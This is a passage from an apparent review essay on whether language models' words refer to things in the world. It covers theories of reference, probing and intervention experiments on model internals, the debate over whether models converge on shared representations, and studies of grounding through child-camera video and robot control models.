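The second premise relies on the ordinary sense in which smoke carries information about fire. Zebras affected the people who saw them, those people wrote about zebras, and their writing shaped the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with most people's knowledge of enriched uranium, which also comes entirely from others. They add that the form of language often resembles what it describes. "Veni, vidi, vici", for instance, lists Caesar's actions in the order they happened.

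In their later reflections on the paper, they accept that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on people's reports. But they deny that this makes the meaning derived. A person's thoughts about uranium also originate with other people, and are still about uranium when nobody is interpreting them.

Carrying information about something is not enough to refer to it, since every effect carries some information about its cause. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. When a model is learning only to predict text, the immediate standard of success is whether it predicts the next token, so predicting a falsehood that people often write counts as a success. Fine-tuning can introduce a different standard. In preference tuning, judges compare pairs of answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable.

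Suppose the judges care only about truth, and the model produces "Wild zebras live in Africa" and "Wild zebras live in Norway". The judges prefer the first answer, and training strengthens whatever states in the model favoured it. Success in training now depends on where wild zebras live. If a state persists because it carries information about where they live, then carrying that information has become its function. The model may still produce false sentences about zebras, and these count as mistakes because the state has this function.

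The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure. Models are already impressive without it, so it would be odd if their words had meaning only after fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply, rightly it seems, that how impressive a system is has little to do with whether its states refer. Simple animals can have states that represent things, and a complicated system may have none.

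A more serious difficulty is that judges reward answers they believe, even when those answers are false. If all the judges thought that zebras lived in Norway, training would favour the answer "Norway". The states that training reinforces in the model may therefore have the function of tracking what people would say about zebras, rather than facts about zebras. As long as the judges are usually right, both descriptions fit the training equally well, just as "fly" and "small dark thing" both fit what the frog catches.

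Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers worry too much about such indeterminacy, because a scientific theory of representation only has to explain behaviour. That may be acceptable for the frog. But for a language model, the question is whether "zebra" refers to zebras or to what people say about zebras, and Floridi and colleagues disagree with Coelho Mollo and Millière on this point.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's later reflections, raised another objection: engineers also tune the controller that keeps a machine at a steady speed, and keep the settings that work. He asked how this differs from fine-tuning, since people judge the success in both cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière could allow that some controllers have states that refer, because they attribute only reference to language models, not understanding or a mind. But reference would then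 be a more modest achievement than the word suggests.

The theory also makes reference depend on history, as in the Swampman case. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a new model filled with random numbers that happen to match those of a trained model exactly. The two models would answer every question alike, but only the trained one would have states that refer. The untrained one could soon acquire some through fine-tuning. If this is correct, no conversation with a model can show whether its words refer, because that also depends on how the model was trained.

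### Prediction alone, and alien contents

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that training on prediction alone is sometimes enough to produce reference. People can describe one situation in a vast number of ways. A model could memorise the descriptions, but it can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation behind them, so training would favour states that do this. The case is clearest for models that learn to predict moves in a board game, where strict rules determine which moves are possible. Ordinary text has few such rules, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction to produce reference only in limited areas.

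They also suggest that a prompt can set a standard of correctness that lies outside language. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave a model a few colour words paired with numerical colour codes, then asked it for the code for another word, such as "cyan". Whether the model's answer is right depends on the colour that the word names. Harnad would presumably answer that the model has only matched one string of characters with another.

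Their later reflections add that a model's states might refer to things for which people have no concept. A model has a very different history from a person's and succeeds at different tasks, so training may lead it to group things into different categories. For example, a state that helps the model write about zebras might track something closer to "animals that tourists photograph on safari".

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a sentence gets its meaning from the internal states that helped produce it, and they note that people could misinterpret a model whose states differ from what they assume. A user might read "zebra" and think of zebras when the state behind the word was about something else. Showing that a state refers to something would therefore not show that it refers to what the word normally does.

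They also leave open whether theories designed for animals are the right ones for neural networks. A better theory would still have to distinguish content from mere correlation and explain how a state can be wrong.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the only kind that matters here, but thinks the vector grounding problem is still unsolved.

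### Reference by inheritance

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that text is more than form, because the strings of symbols a model receives as input have histories that connect them to their referents. For example, the name "Napoleon" appears in a history book because of a chain of speakers and writers that goes back to Napoleon.

Their argument draws on externalism, the view Kripke and Putnam developed in the 1970s that a word can refer through the way a community uses it, whatever the individual speaker knows. Kripke's example was Giuseppe Peano, whom many people know only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic. Richard Dedekind found those axioms first, so the only description these people have of Peano fits Dedekind instead. But they still refer to Peano when they say "Peano", because they got the name from others whose use of it goes back to him.

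According to this argument, a word refers if the speaker's use of it continues a practice in which it already refers. A language model's use of "Peano" continues such a practice, so its word "Peano" refers to Peano. The argument does not require the model to have any particular vectors, and it works even if everything the model writes about Peano is false.

The doubtful premise is that the model continues the practice. Ants that happen to trace "Peano" in the sand do not refer to anyone, because their path has nothing to do with the name. A model, by contrast, would not write "Peano" if people had not done so. But a cliff also echoes "Peano" only because someone said it, and nobody thinks the cliff refers to him.

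In addition to a causal chain, Kripke required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" because they like the sound lacks this intention and starts a new use of the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's demand for speakers' intentions is therefore a problem for this position too. According to Rhee's summary, the philosopher Steffen Koch argued in 2025 that models can inherit the reference of names and certain other basic terms through a mechanism that keeps the models' use of them in line with the original use.

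A model is at least a better candidate for reference than an echo. It uses "Napoleon" for the emperor in sentences nobody has written before, and it can correct itself if a user points out that it has confused two people. These abilities help keep later uses of the name attached to the same person, which is part of what an intention does in a human speaker. If Kripke's condition was meant only to exclude cases like the aardvark, consistent use may be enough.

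The answer about alien contents is also different if the model's words inherit their reference. Its word "zebra" refers to zebras because English speakers use it for zebras, even if a state inside the model tracks animals that tourists photograph. The same is true of a person with odd ideas about zebras.

### Which Paris?

In June 2026, Rhee accepted that models can inherit reference but argued that a chain of uses explains too little. One chain links the name "Paris" to the capital of France, and another links it to a town in Texas. The two chains alone do not explain how a model continues "The Louvre is in Paris" with facts about France and "He grew up in Paris, Texas" with facts about Texas.

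Rhee proposes that a word refers through a "referential profile" rather than through any single image or definition. The profile is an organised set of ways to identify something, describe it, distinguish it from similar things, draw inferences about it and correct mistakes. If "Paris" makes one person think of the Eiffel Tower and another remember a childhood trip, they can still talk about the same city because their profiles overlap and each can correct the other.

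A language model has no memories of Paris, but the profiles leave patterns in text. If these patterns recur often enough and in enough different contexts, training stores them across the model's numerical parameters. The words of a prompt then activate the relevant patterns. Rhee concludes that models may have a "derivative" form of reference, which comes from human practice and differs from human reference.

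Rhee's proposal is more useful as an account of how a model uses a word than as an argument that the word refers. Floridi and colleagues could accept everything Rhee writes about patterns and still call the result borrowed. Rhee also holds that we credit other people with reference because of what they publicly do with words, since we cannot inspect their thoughts. Language models now do most of these things, so performance alone does not explain why their reference is only derivative. Rhee has to appeal to where the profiles came from, but a person's profile of Napoleon also comes from text. To explain the difference between people and models, Rhee would need something like Harnad's point that people have a base of direct experience.

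### Does the problem arise at all?

Gubelmann thinks all these attempts to solve the grounding problem for language models are unnecessary. In his view, the problem arises only if we accept one of two theories. One is Fodor's version of the computational theory of mind, on which thinking consists of manipulating symbols in an inner language of thought. The other is a theory of meaning on which each word has to map onto an object. He argues that neither theory gives us a good reason to raise the problem for language models.

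The symbols in Fodor's inner language would be unconscious, so no community could agree on how to use them. Something else has to connect them to the world, and Harnad was right to ask what. English words are different because people use them according to shared norms. "This is a dog" makes a claim and "tkr br drkg" doesn't, because English speakers have norms for using only the first. Gubelmann thinks these norms leave patterns in text, from which a model can infer the norms.

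Gubelmann offers a test for whether grounding is an engineering problem or a philosophical one. If theorists changed how they thought about grounding, a philosophical problem would disappear, but an engineering problem would remain because the system would still fail at something. He concludes that only the philosophical problem is left, since the octopus can learn to give good advice about bears.

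Gubelmann's case against an inner language in language models was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Fodor posited such a language in people mainly because they can produce and understand endlessly many new sentences, and because their thoughts are related systematically, as when they draw deductive inferences. Gubelmann found no solid evidence that language models share these abilities, and cited their weakness at deduction. Models have since become far better at formal reasoning, which weakens his reason for denying that they use an inner language but does not prove that they do. He accepts that new findings could force him to reconsider.

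Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether vectors represent things. This question also does not depend on an inner language, since one can ask it without thinking that the vectors work like words. Gubelmann would demand a reason to treat the vectors as representations at all. That is reasonable, and research on the internal workings of models may be able to provide such a reason.

Gubelmann's view of meaning also depends on actual dogs. The norm for "dog" is, roughly, to use the word for dogs, and people could not maintain that norm without ever dealing with dogs. The community supplies the connection between the word and the animals, so each speaker doesn't have to. His position is therefore close to inheritance, and it raises the same question of whether a model takes part in the practice or only reproduces its results.

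In the slides for a workshop talk, Gubelmann (2024) adds that dissolving the grounding problem does not mean that a model understands meaning. It does not understand meaning on the theory he prefers, which comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Floridi and colleagues also draw on Brandom, and hold that anyone who takes part in a linguistic practice must be able to give reasons, make commitments and bear responsibility for a claim. A reward in training changes a model's parameters, but the model cannot consider the reward as a reason and reject it. People therefore use the model within their linguistic practices, but it does not take part in them.

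Models can now give reasons on request and withdraw a claim after an objection. They plainly lack responsibility, since nobody blames or sues the model for what it writes. But reference may not require responsibility, since a small child who says "dog" has hardly any and still seems to be talking about the dog.

Gubelmann also treats the success of language models as evidence for his theory of meaning, because a theory based on mapping words to objects led Bender and Koller to predict a failure that did not happen. The models' success does count against that prediction, but Harnad and Floridi explain that success through the patterns in human text, so it does not show which theory of meaning is correct.

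### Facts about models and the meaning of "refer"

Some of these disagreements are about what models do and how they work, but others would remain even if everyone knew everything about a particular model.

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Can a text-only model deal with requests unlike those in its training text? | Facts about performance |
| Does any internal state track zebras, and does the model use it? | Facts about how the model works |
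| Did training keep the state because it tracks zebras? | Facts about training, and a theory of functions |
| Does information count if it comes only through other people's writing? | What "refer" means |
| Must a speaker have dealt directly with at least some things? | What "refer" means |
| Can a word refer through its community, whatever happens inside the speaker? | What "refer" means |
| Must a speaker be responsible for what it claims? | What "refer" means |

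Harnad could agree with Mandelkern and Linzen on every fact about a text-only model and still disagree with them about whether its word "zebra" refers to zebras, because they have different requirements for reference. Harnad requires direct interaction with the world, which everyone accepts the model has not had. Mandelkern and Linzen require a history of use. Everyone accepts that the model's words have such a history, though people disagree about whether the model continues it.

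A theory of reference also has to fit human speakers, so the dispute is not a matter of taste. The Peano example counts against any theory that requires a speaker to know something true and distinctive about the referent. It does not count against Harnad's requirement, because everyone who has misidentified Peano has also handled cups and seen dogs. To test that requirement, we would need a speaker who had mastered a language without any such experience. No human has done this, so our intuitions about human speech give little guidance about language models.

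The best choice of theory may therefore depend on what someone wants to explain. Inherited reference is enough to judge whether a model's sentence is true. "Wild zebras live in Norway" is false because of where zebras live, whatever produced the sentence. Harnad wants to explain how people come to understand words, but a system that learned everything from people's descriptions leaves out the first step. Predicting when a model will make mistakes about zebras requires knowing what its internal states track, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

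## What do experiments find inside language models?

Models trained only on text develop internal states that match how some things in the world, including colours and places, are arranged. In a few cases, researchers have also shown that a model uses such states to produce its output. These findings don't settle whether the states refer to anything, because answering that question also requires a theory of reference.

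### Probes, interventions and comparisons

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector for every token. Researchers study these vectors, the model's internal states, by training a small separate program called a probe to predict some property from them. For example, to test whether a model encodes where cities are, they could collect its states for thousands of city names, train a probe on most of them to output latitude and longitude, and test it on the rest. A good score shows that the states carry information about location. But the model may never use this information, and a powerful probe can compute much of the answer itself. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in a vector.

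An intervention changes one of the model's internal states, or switches off part of the model, while it runs. If changing the state that seems to encode Paris's location makes the model list different nearby towns, the model was using that state.

Researchers can also compare the geometry of two sets of vectors. For each set, they make a table of how similar every pair of items is, like the cosine table for "horse", "zebra", "hot" and "cold". They then measure how well the two tables agree. One set might come from a language model and the other from an image model, human judgements or brain recordings.

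| Claim | What would support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The states mirror the world | A successful probe or a matching geometry | Whether the model uses them |
| The model uses the states | An intervention that changes the output as predicted | What the states refer to |
| The states are about the world | Evidence of this kind, together with a theory of reference | Whether the theory is correct |

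### Colours, directions and Othello

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors for colour words in text-trained models with a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements matched significantly, and warm colours matched better than cool ones.

In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick published the colour-code experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite. They also drew small grids in text, showed a model which position counted as "left", and tested it on related words such as "right". The largest model, a version of GPT-3, extended the pattern to several words it had not been shown, while smaller models did worse. The large model had evidently learned from text how such words are related, so a few examples were enough to connect the whole set to a new grid.

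The best-known intervention experiment uses Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, they could still work out what was on each square from the network's internal states. When they altered those states as if a disc had changed colour, the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it was using the states to make its predictions.

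Linear probes did poorly in that study, which left some doubt about how much the more powerful probes had contributed to the result. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well if they classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether they were black or white. The network had represented the board in different categories from the ones the researchers first looked for.

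Othello is a favourable case because its rules are strict. It also shows the difference between using a structure and referring to something. A program generated most of the training games, so those games had no actual discs or boards for the network's states to refer to.

Models trained on ordinary text give less direct evidence, but Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could estimate the coordinates of real places from a language model's internal states. Those states correspond to actual geography, although a successful probe does not show that the model uses this information.

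### Which features of human concepts come from text?

A person's concept of a flower includes its smell and the feel of its petals. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much of such concepts models can recover. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales covered properties such as emotional value and size, six covered the senses, and five covered movement of different parts of the body.

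They then asked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence of such a shortfall:

| Kind of feature | GPT-3.5 and PaLM (text only) | GPT-4 and Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Sensory | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Motor | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

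The text-only models fell short on every sensory and motor scale. The motor ratings from PaLM, an earlier Google model, had almost no relation to people's. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe these movements in writing, or that knowledge of them depends more on having a body. Training on images probably helped with the visual scales, but it cannot fully explain the right-hand column, because GPT-4 accounts for all six sensory and motor successes there and Gemini for none.

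Newer models do better when researchers ask them for ratings. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 when two groups of people's ratings are correlated with each other. Larger models generally did better.

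The models matched people much less closely when asked to list any properties or situations they associated with abstract words such as "justice". Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into sensorimotor experience, feelings and other internal states, social content, and word associations, then compared how often models and people gave each kind for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded about 0.38, against 0.97 between groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and resembled one another more than they resembled people. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78 per cent of the human level when rating but only 32 per cent when listing.

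So the models have information about how people experience things, but they use it differently from people when a prompt doesn't ask for it. This difference is a good reason to doubt that their concepts work like human ones. It is weaker evidence about whether the models can refer to things, since a model could refer to justice without listing the feelings people associate with it.

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two small models from Google's Gemma 3 family. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state down into a few active features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has one recognisable role. For most scales, including the sensory ones, the best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. Choosing the best of many features inflates these correlations somewhat, but chance alone would not produce such high values over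 751 words.

For some scales, the feature tracked human ratings better than the model's own ratings did, so the model's answers evidently did not reflect everything a probe could find. When the researchers held a "social" feature at a high value in the smaller model, it listed 14.7 per cent more social properties. Doing the same with a "sensory" feature increased the number of sensorimotor properties by 5.3 per cent. The researchers treat this only as a check that they had labelled the features sensibly, because forcing a feature high overrides the model's normal workings. Some features also responded to words outside their supposed category.

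### From a scene to a word

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to watch a link between a word and a scene develop. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The "book" in the note "asked for a new book" was therefore initially no more connected to the spoken word "book" than to any other word.

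They tested 100 common nouns. For each noun, they measured the network's surprisal, which is higher the less probable the network makes the correct word, and compared two situations:

```
gain = surprisal of spoken "book" after a scene with a different object
       − surprisal of spoken "book" after a scene with a book
```

A positive gain means the matching scene helps the network predict the word. The gain grew steadily in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. At first it was largest for words whose two tokens often appeared near each other in the training text. That connection later weakened while the gain kept growing, so how often the tokens appear together does not fully explain the gain. The LSTM, an older kind of network, learned which tokens occurred together but showed almost no gain.

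The researchers traced the effect in a 12-layer transformer to a few attention heads in the middle layers. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and these carried it from the object in the scene to the point where the network predicts the spoken word. Switching them off raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, whereas switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76.

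This is strong evidence that the network uses the link. But the "scene" in this experiment is a string of tokens that a transcriber wrote, so the heads connect one set of symbols to another, as a bilingual dictionary does. Wu and colleagues accept that people can view this part of their work as a study of symbol binding, or how symbols become connected to one another. They also replaced the notes with photographs, and found heads that carried information from the part of the image showing the object. Switching off those heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. The photographs make the network's input depend on light from a real object, though the network still learned only to predict what people said about it.

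### Matching two spaces without a dictionary

If models trained on text all learn much the same structure, a program should be able to translate one model's vectors into another's without any examples of matching pairs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a program, vec2vec, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. In one test, it translated vectors for passages of text, and the closest match among 8,192 candidates was the right passage 99 per cent of the time. The translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the correct ones. Without translation, the cosine similarity was −0.03 and matching did no better than guessing.

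A simpler method of matching the two spaces reached an average cosine similarity of 0.70 but almost never ranked the right passage first. An average similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two spaces have the same detailed structure, because it can hide mismatches between individual items.

Both models in such a test learned from human writing, so vec2vec shows that one record of text resembles another. Comparisons with images bear more directly on grounding. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched ten categories in a vision model with ten in a language model, using only the relations among the categories within each model. Ten items can be paired with ten others in 3,628,800 ways, and in the most successful cases the pairing that fitted best was entirely correct. A method designed to work on a larger scale correctly labelled 51.1 per cent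 of a standard set of images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Matching becomes easier with a few known pairs. In a study of children's early concepts by Aho and colleagues, which Ramidi and Scharp also describe, a simulated learner had to match two new words with two new images by comparing them with pairs it already knew. It chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time with about 21 known pairs and about 90 per cent with 83. Guessing would give 50 per cent. This resembles Harnad's design, in which a small set of grounded words supports the rest, except that the learner relied on similarities between words instead of definitions.

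These results show that text preserves enough of the structure of visible things that very little further information is needed to connect the two, but they do not refute the permutation argument.

### Are models converging on one picture of the world?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They named it after Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this view, texts and photographs are different shadows of the same world, and better models recover more of that world from them.

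Part of their argument is mathematical. Suppose the world consists of events, and that photographs and sentences both record them. A standard measure of how strongly two kinds of event go together is

```
PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )
```

If horses appear in 10 per cent of events, saddles in 5 per cent and both in 4 per cent, the two occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, since 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.05) = 8. Some training methods arrange vectors so that their products approximate these ratios. If every event has exactly one photograph and one sentence, the ratios are the same in both media, and with enough data both networks should learn the same geometry.

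Ramidi and Scharp object that much writing does not record events. "Dragon" lies close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, and its Portuguese equivalent has the corresponding neighbours, although dragons don't exist. That structure must come from what people imagine and write, so a geometry shared by two languages is not always evidence that both reflect the same world.

The evidence for convergence was that larger and more capable language models matched vision models more closely. Gröger, Wen and Brbić retested this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), using 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 images with text. They identified two reasons why bigger models can seem more alike than they are. Long vectors produce some similarity by chance when there are few items to compare. Models with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers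 usually report only the best match.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the images, so that they no longer belonged with their texts, and repeating the whole calculation many times. They set a threshold that the shuffled data would rarely exceed and rescaled the real score:

```
corrected score = (observed − threshold) / (maximum − threshold)
```

With a threshold of 0.30 and a maximum of 1, a score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14. Scores below the threshold become zero.

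After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between nearest neighbours. The researchers calculated this overlap by listing the ten items closest to each item in each model and counting how many appeared in both lists. By chance, the two lists would share about 1 per cent of their members. The nearest neighbours in better models therefore match more often, but there is much less evidence that all the distances match. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, about neighbours, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

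Other researchers dispute what the correction shows. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two measures differ in more than scale, since one compares relations and the other compares distances. It reports agreement between models in the shortest network of links that joins all the items, and treats this as evidence of shared structure across the whole space. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that about 88 per cent of the links shared by the two models' networks join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local result.

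Shi and colleagues also argue that correcting the best score across many layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared the models at a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its original direction after correction. They conclude that whether the overall geometry converges remains an open question.

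Another critique, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap between neighbours collapses when researchers use many more items. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. Among a thousand photographs, a horse's ten nearest neighbours may include donkeys and zebras, but among a million they may all be horses in similar poses. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed fairly stable. The safest reading is that the models share broad groupings but are less alike in their fine distinctions.

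### Is matching structure with the right history enough?

In February 2026, Ramidi and Scharp proposed that such matches could help solve the symbol grounding problem. People who write about a hike tend to use "mountain" and "trail" together because they encounter mountains and trails together. Patterns among things cause patterns among words through human experience. Under their proposal, a model's words are grounded if they have "the right co-occurrence patterns that are caused in the right way".

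The causal condition makes this proposal better than an appeal to structure alone. Swapping the horse and the zebra leaves a table of similarities unchanged, but mostly horses led people to write "horse". But Harnad had already objected to the phrase "in the right way" when Fodor and other symbolists relied on it, and the phrase hides the same difficulty here. Zebras, paintings of horses and other people's stories have all influenced how people use the word, and the proposal does not explain why "horse" refers only to horses. Ramidi and Scharp acknowledge that it is a sketch and that they have not worked out the details.

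The proposal is also too easy to satisfy. Counts of how often "horse" occurs near "gallop" in real books would have a suitable pattern and a suitable history, so a printed table of those counts would be grounded. Yet marks on paper are Harnad's standard example of ungrounded symbols. Ramidi and Scharp could exclude the table by requiring a system to use the patterns, but their formula doesn't include that condition.

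In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that a condition of this kind is necessary. They argue that matching geometry can't solve the disjunction problem, which is how to separate what a state represents from whatever else triggers it. Following Shea, they look to what a state does for the system, including how later parts use it. They therefore recommend studying which components of a model help it perform particular tasks, as researchers did by intervening on Othello networks and attention heads.

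Ramidi and Scharp themselves raise two doubts about the shared structure. Similar training methods may produce similar structures from different data. Cameras also record the light that human eyes can see, usually from human eye level, so photographs and texts may match because people made both. These doubts count against the claim that models have found the fundamental structure of reality. They matter less for grounding, because a word can refer to horses even if only humans would group those animals together.

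None of these experiments tests whether training preserved a state because it carries information about the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory requires. An experiment could test this by finding a state that follows a common false belief, fine-tuning the model with judges who know the truth, and checking whether the state changes to follow the facts. This would still not fully separate the facts from the judges' beliefs, since the two would match. Separating them would require the model's success in training to depend on something the judges could also get wrong, such as the result of a measurement nobody had yet made.

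## Do cameras, robot bodies and tools ground a model's words?

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a camera or a body helps a model's words refer to things only if the model's training uses it. Harnad has a stricter requirement, that a system must learn its categories by acting on the things it names. Enactive philosophers, who explain the mind through the way living things keep themselves alive, doubt that even this is enough. All three views apply to existing systems, since many models now process images, control robots or operate software.

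### How training joins a word to pictures

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with captions from the web. It consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that does the same for a caption. Training takes a batch of pairs and adjusts both networks so that each picture's vector lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of the others. For each picture, the current vectors imply a probability for every caption in the batch:

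```
P(caption | picture) = exp(s / τ)
                       / sum of exp(s' / τ) over all captions in the batch
```

Here s is the cosine between the picture and its caption, s' is the picture's cosine with each caption in turn, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences. Suppose a batch has only two pairs, and a photograph of a horse has a cosine of 0.3 with "a horse in a field" and 0.2 with "a zebra drinking". If τ is 0.07, the right caption gets a probability of 0.81, and training pushes this towards 1. A second calculation does the same for choosing a picture for each caption.

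Other systems connect a vision model to a language model after each has been trained separately. A small layer converts the vision model's vectors into vectors that the language model can process as if they were words. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2023 experiment by Merullo and colleagues in which a linear conversion, the simplest kind, was often enough to produce accurate captions.

Both methods link "horse" to what horses look like, much as Harnad's feature detectors do. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, usually to describe exactly what the picture shows, while children learn from much messier evidence.

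### A camera on a child's head

For *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues used the contrastive method to train a small network on video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking life and supplied 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. In the test, the network had to match a word to one of four pictures, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

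In a test of 22 common concepts with frames from the child's own videos, the network chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time. CLIP scored 66.7 per cent on the same test. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that utterances were paired with the wrong frames, accuracy fell to 26.7 per cent, so the network had learned from what was in view when people spoke. Its accuracy was much lower, at 34.7 per cent, on clean photographs of 64 kinds of object.

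The network also mistakenly linked "hand" to sand, because people mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand. More video of the child playing in the sandpit would have strengthened the error. A child, by contrast, can wave the hand, wash the sand off it and see what people call it then. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their network learns passively, although it benefits from where the child chose to look and what the child picked up.

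The result holds for other children, with some variation. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, trained separate networks on recordings of three children, over 500 hours in all. On 41 concepts, the best network for each child scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The child whose recordings produced the lowest score often heard both parents discussing something out of view.

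*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The best network scored 81.6 per cent on photographs of 60 objects, but its vision component had already been trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. Networks whose vision components were trained only on the children's videos did far worse, however much data they had. Those vision components could still sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, but the networks had trouble connecting words to objects in cluttered scenes.

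Software judged that the accompanying speech referred to something visible in only 10 per cent of the frames. A network trained on these frames alone reached 88.8 per cent accuracy, and accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers removed them from the full set. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such sparse and badly timed speech. The program first picks out possible objects and follows each one briefly before trying to match them to words.

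These experiments support Harnad's view that a learner can attach names to categories it gets from perception, if its vision is already good enough. They match children's learning less closely. Children recognise few words in their first year, but in their second year they improve much faster than the networks do. Frank and colleagues conclude that grounding alone doesn't produce this acceleration, and suggest that better memory, attention and social understanding may contribute. Toddlers, for example, are very sensitive to what a speaker is attending to.

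### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model receives camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and the current positions of a robot's joints. It outputs the next short stretch of movement. The robot carries this out, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, often controlled by a person.

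Google's RT-2, an early example, outputs movements as tokens, just as it outputs words. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, adds a separate component for movement. Its π0.7, released in April 2026, combines a four-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter "action expert", according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

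These robots come closer to Harnad's Total Turing Test than any chatbot because they can fetch a cup as well as talk about it. But their models learn words from text before being connected to a body. Harnad criticised the symbolists for a similar design, in which a camera is attached to a finished symbol processor. His objection is weaker here because the later training can change how the model processes both words and images.

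The robots also learn differently from Harnad's mushroom foragers, which learn by eating toadstools and falling ill. A model that learns from demonstrations only has to reproduce the demonstrator's movements. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence announced π*0.6, which learns partly from experience, using reinforcement learning to raise its success rate on real tasks. This is closer to what Harnad had in mind.

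### Do the words guide the robot's hand?

If there is only one cup on a table, a robot may pick it up whatever the instruction was. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes a test for this, which keeps an instruction such as "lower the object downward toward the target" fixed and either removes the image or replaces it with one that calls for a different movement. If the robot's direction changes with the image, it was probably following the scene rather than the words.

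*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the opposite failure, arguing that "instruction shortcuts" can override what the cameras show. In one set of tests, Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 received commands outside its training data. Three of the tasks used the same command, to pick up a Coke can and place it on a plate. π0.5 scored 16, 0 and 46 out of 100 on these tasks by one measure, and 6, 0 and 34 by another. Since the command was the same, a grasp of the words can't by itself explain the differences.

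A robot can also choose the right object and then drop it. *APT* (2026) therefore scores whether a robot follows the instruction separately from whether it completes the task. The robot trained by the paper's method followed the instruction 82 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for π0.5, on the set of tests where the two models differed most.

Most success rates combine the two. In *Spatial Representation Distillation and Knowledge Routing for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts with six unfamiliar objects. It succeeded in 80 per cent with a hand-cream bottle, a new kind of object, but in only 40 per cent with a blue cup, which was new only in colour. There may have been few trials, since each object's score is a multiple of 20, but the pattern suggests many failures had little to do with unfamiliar words.

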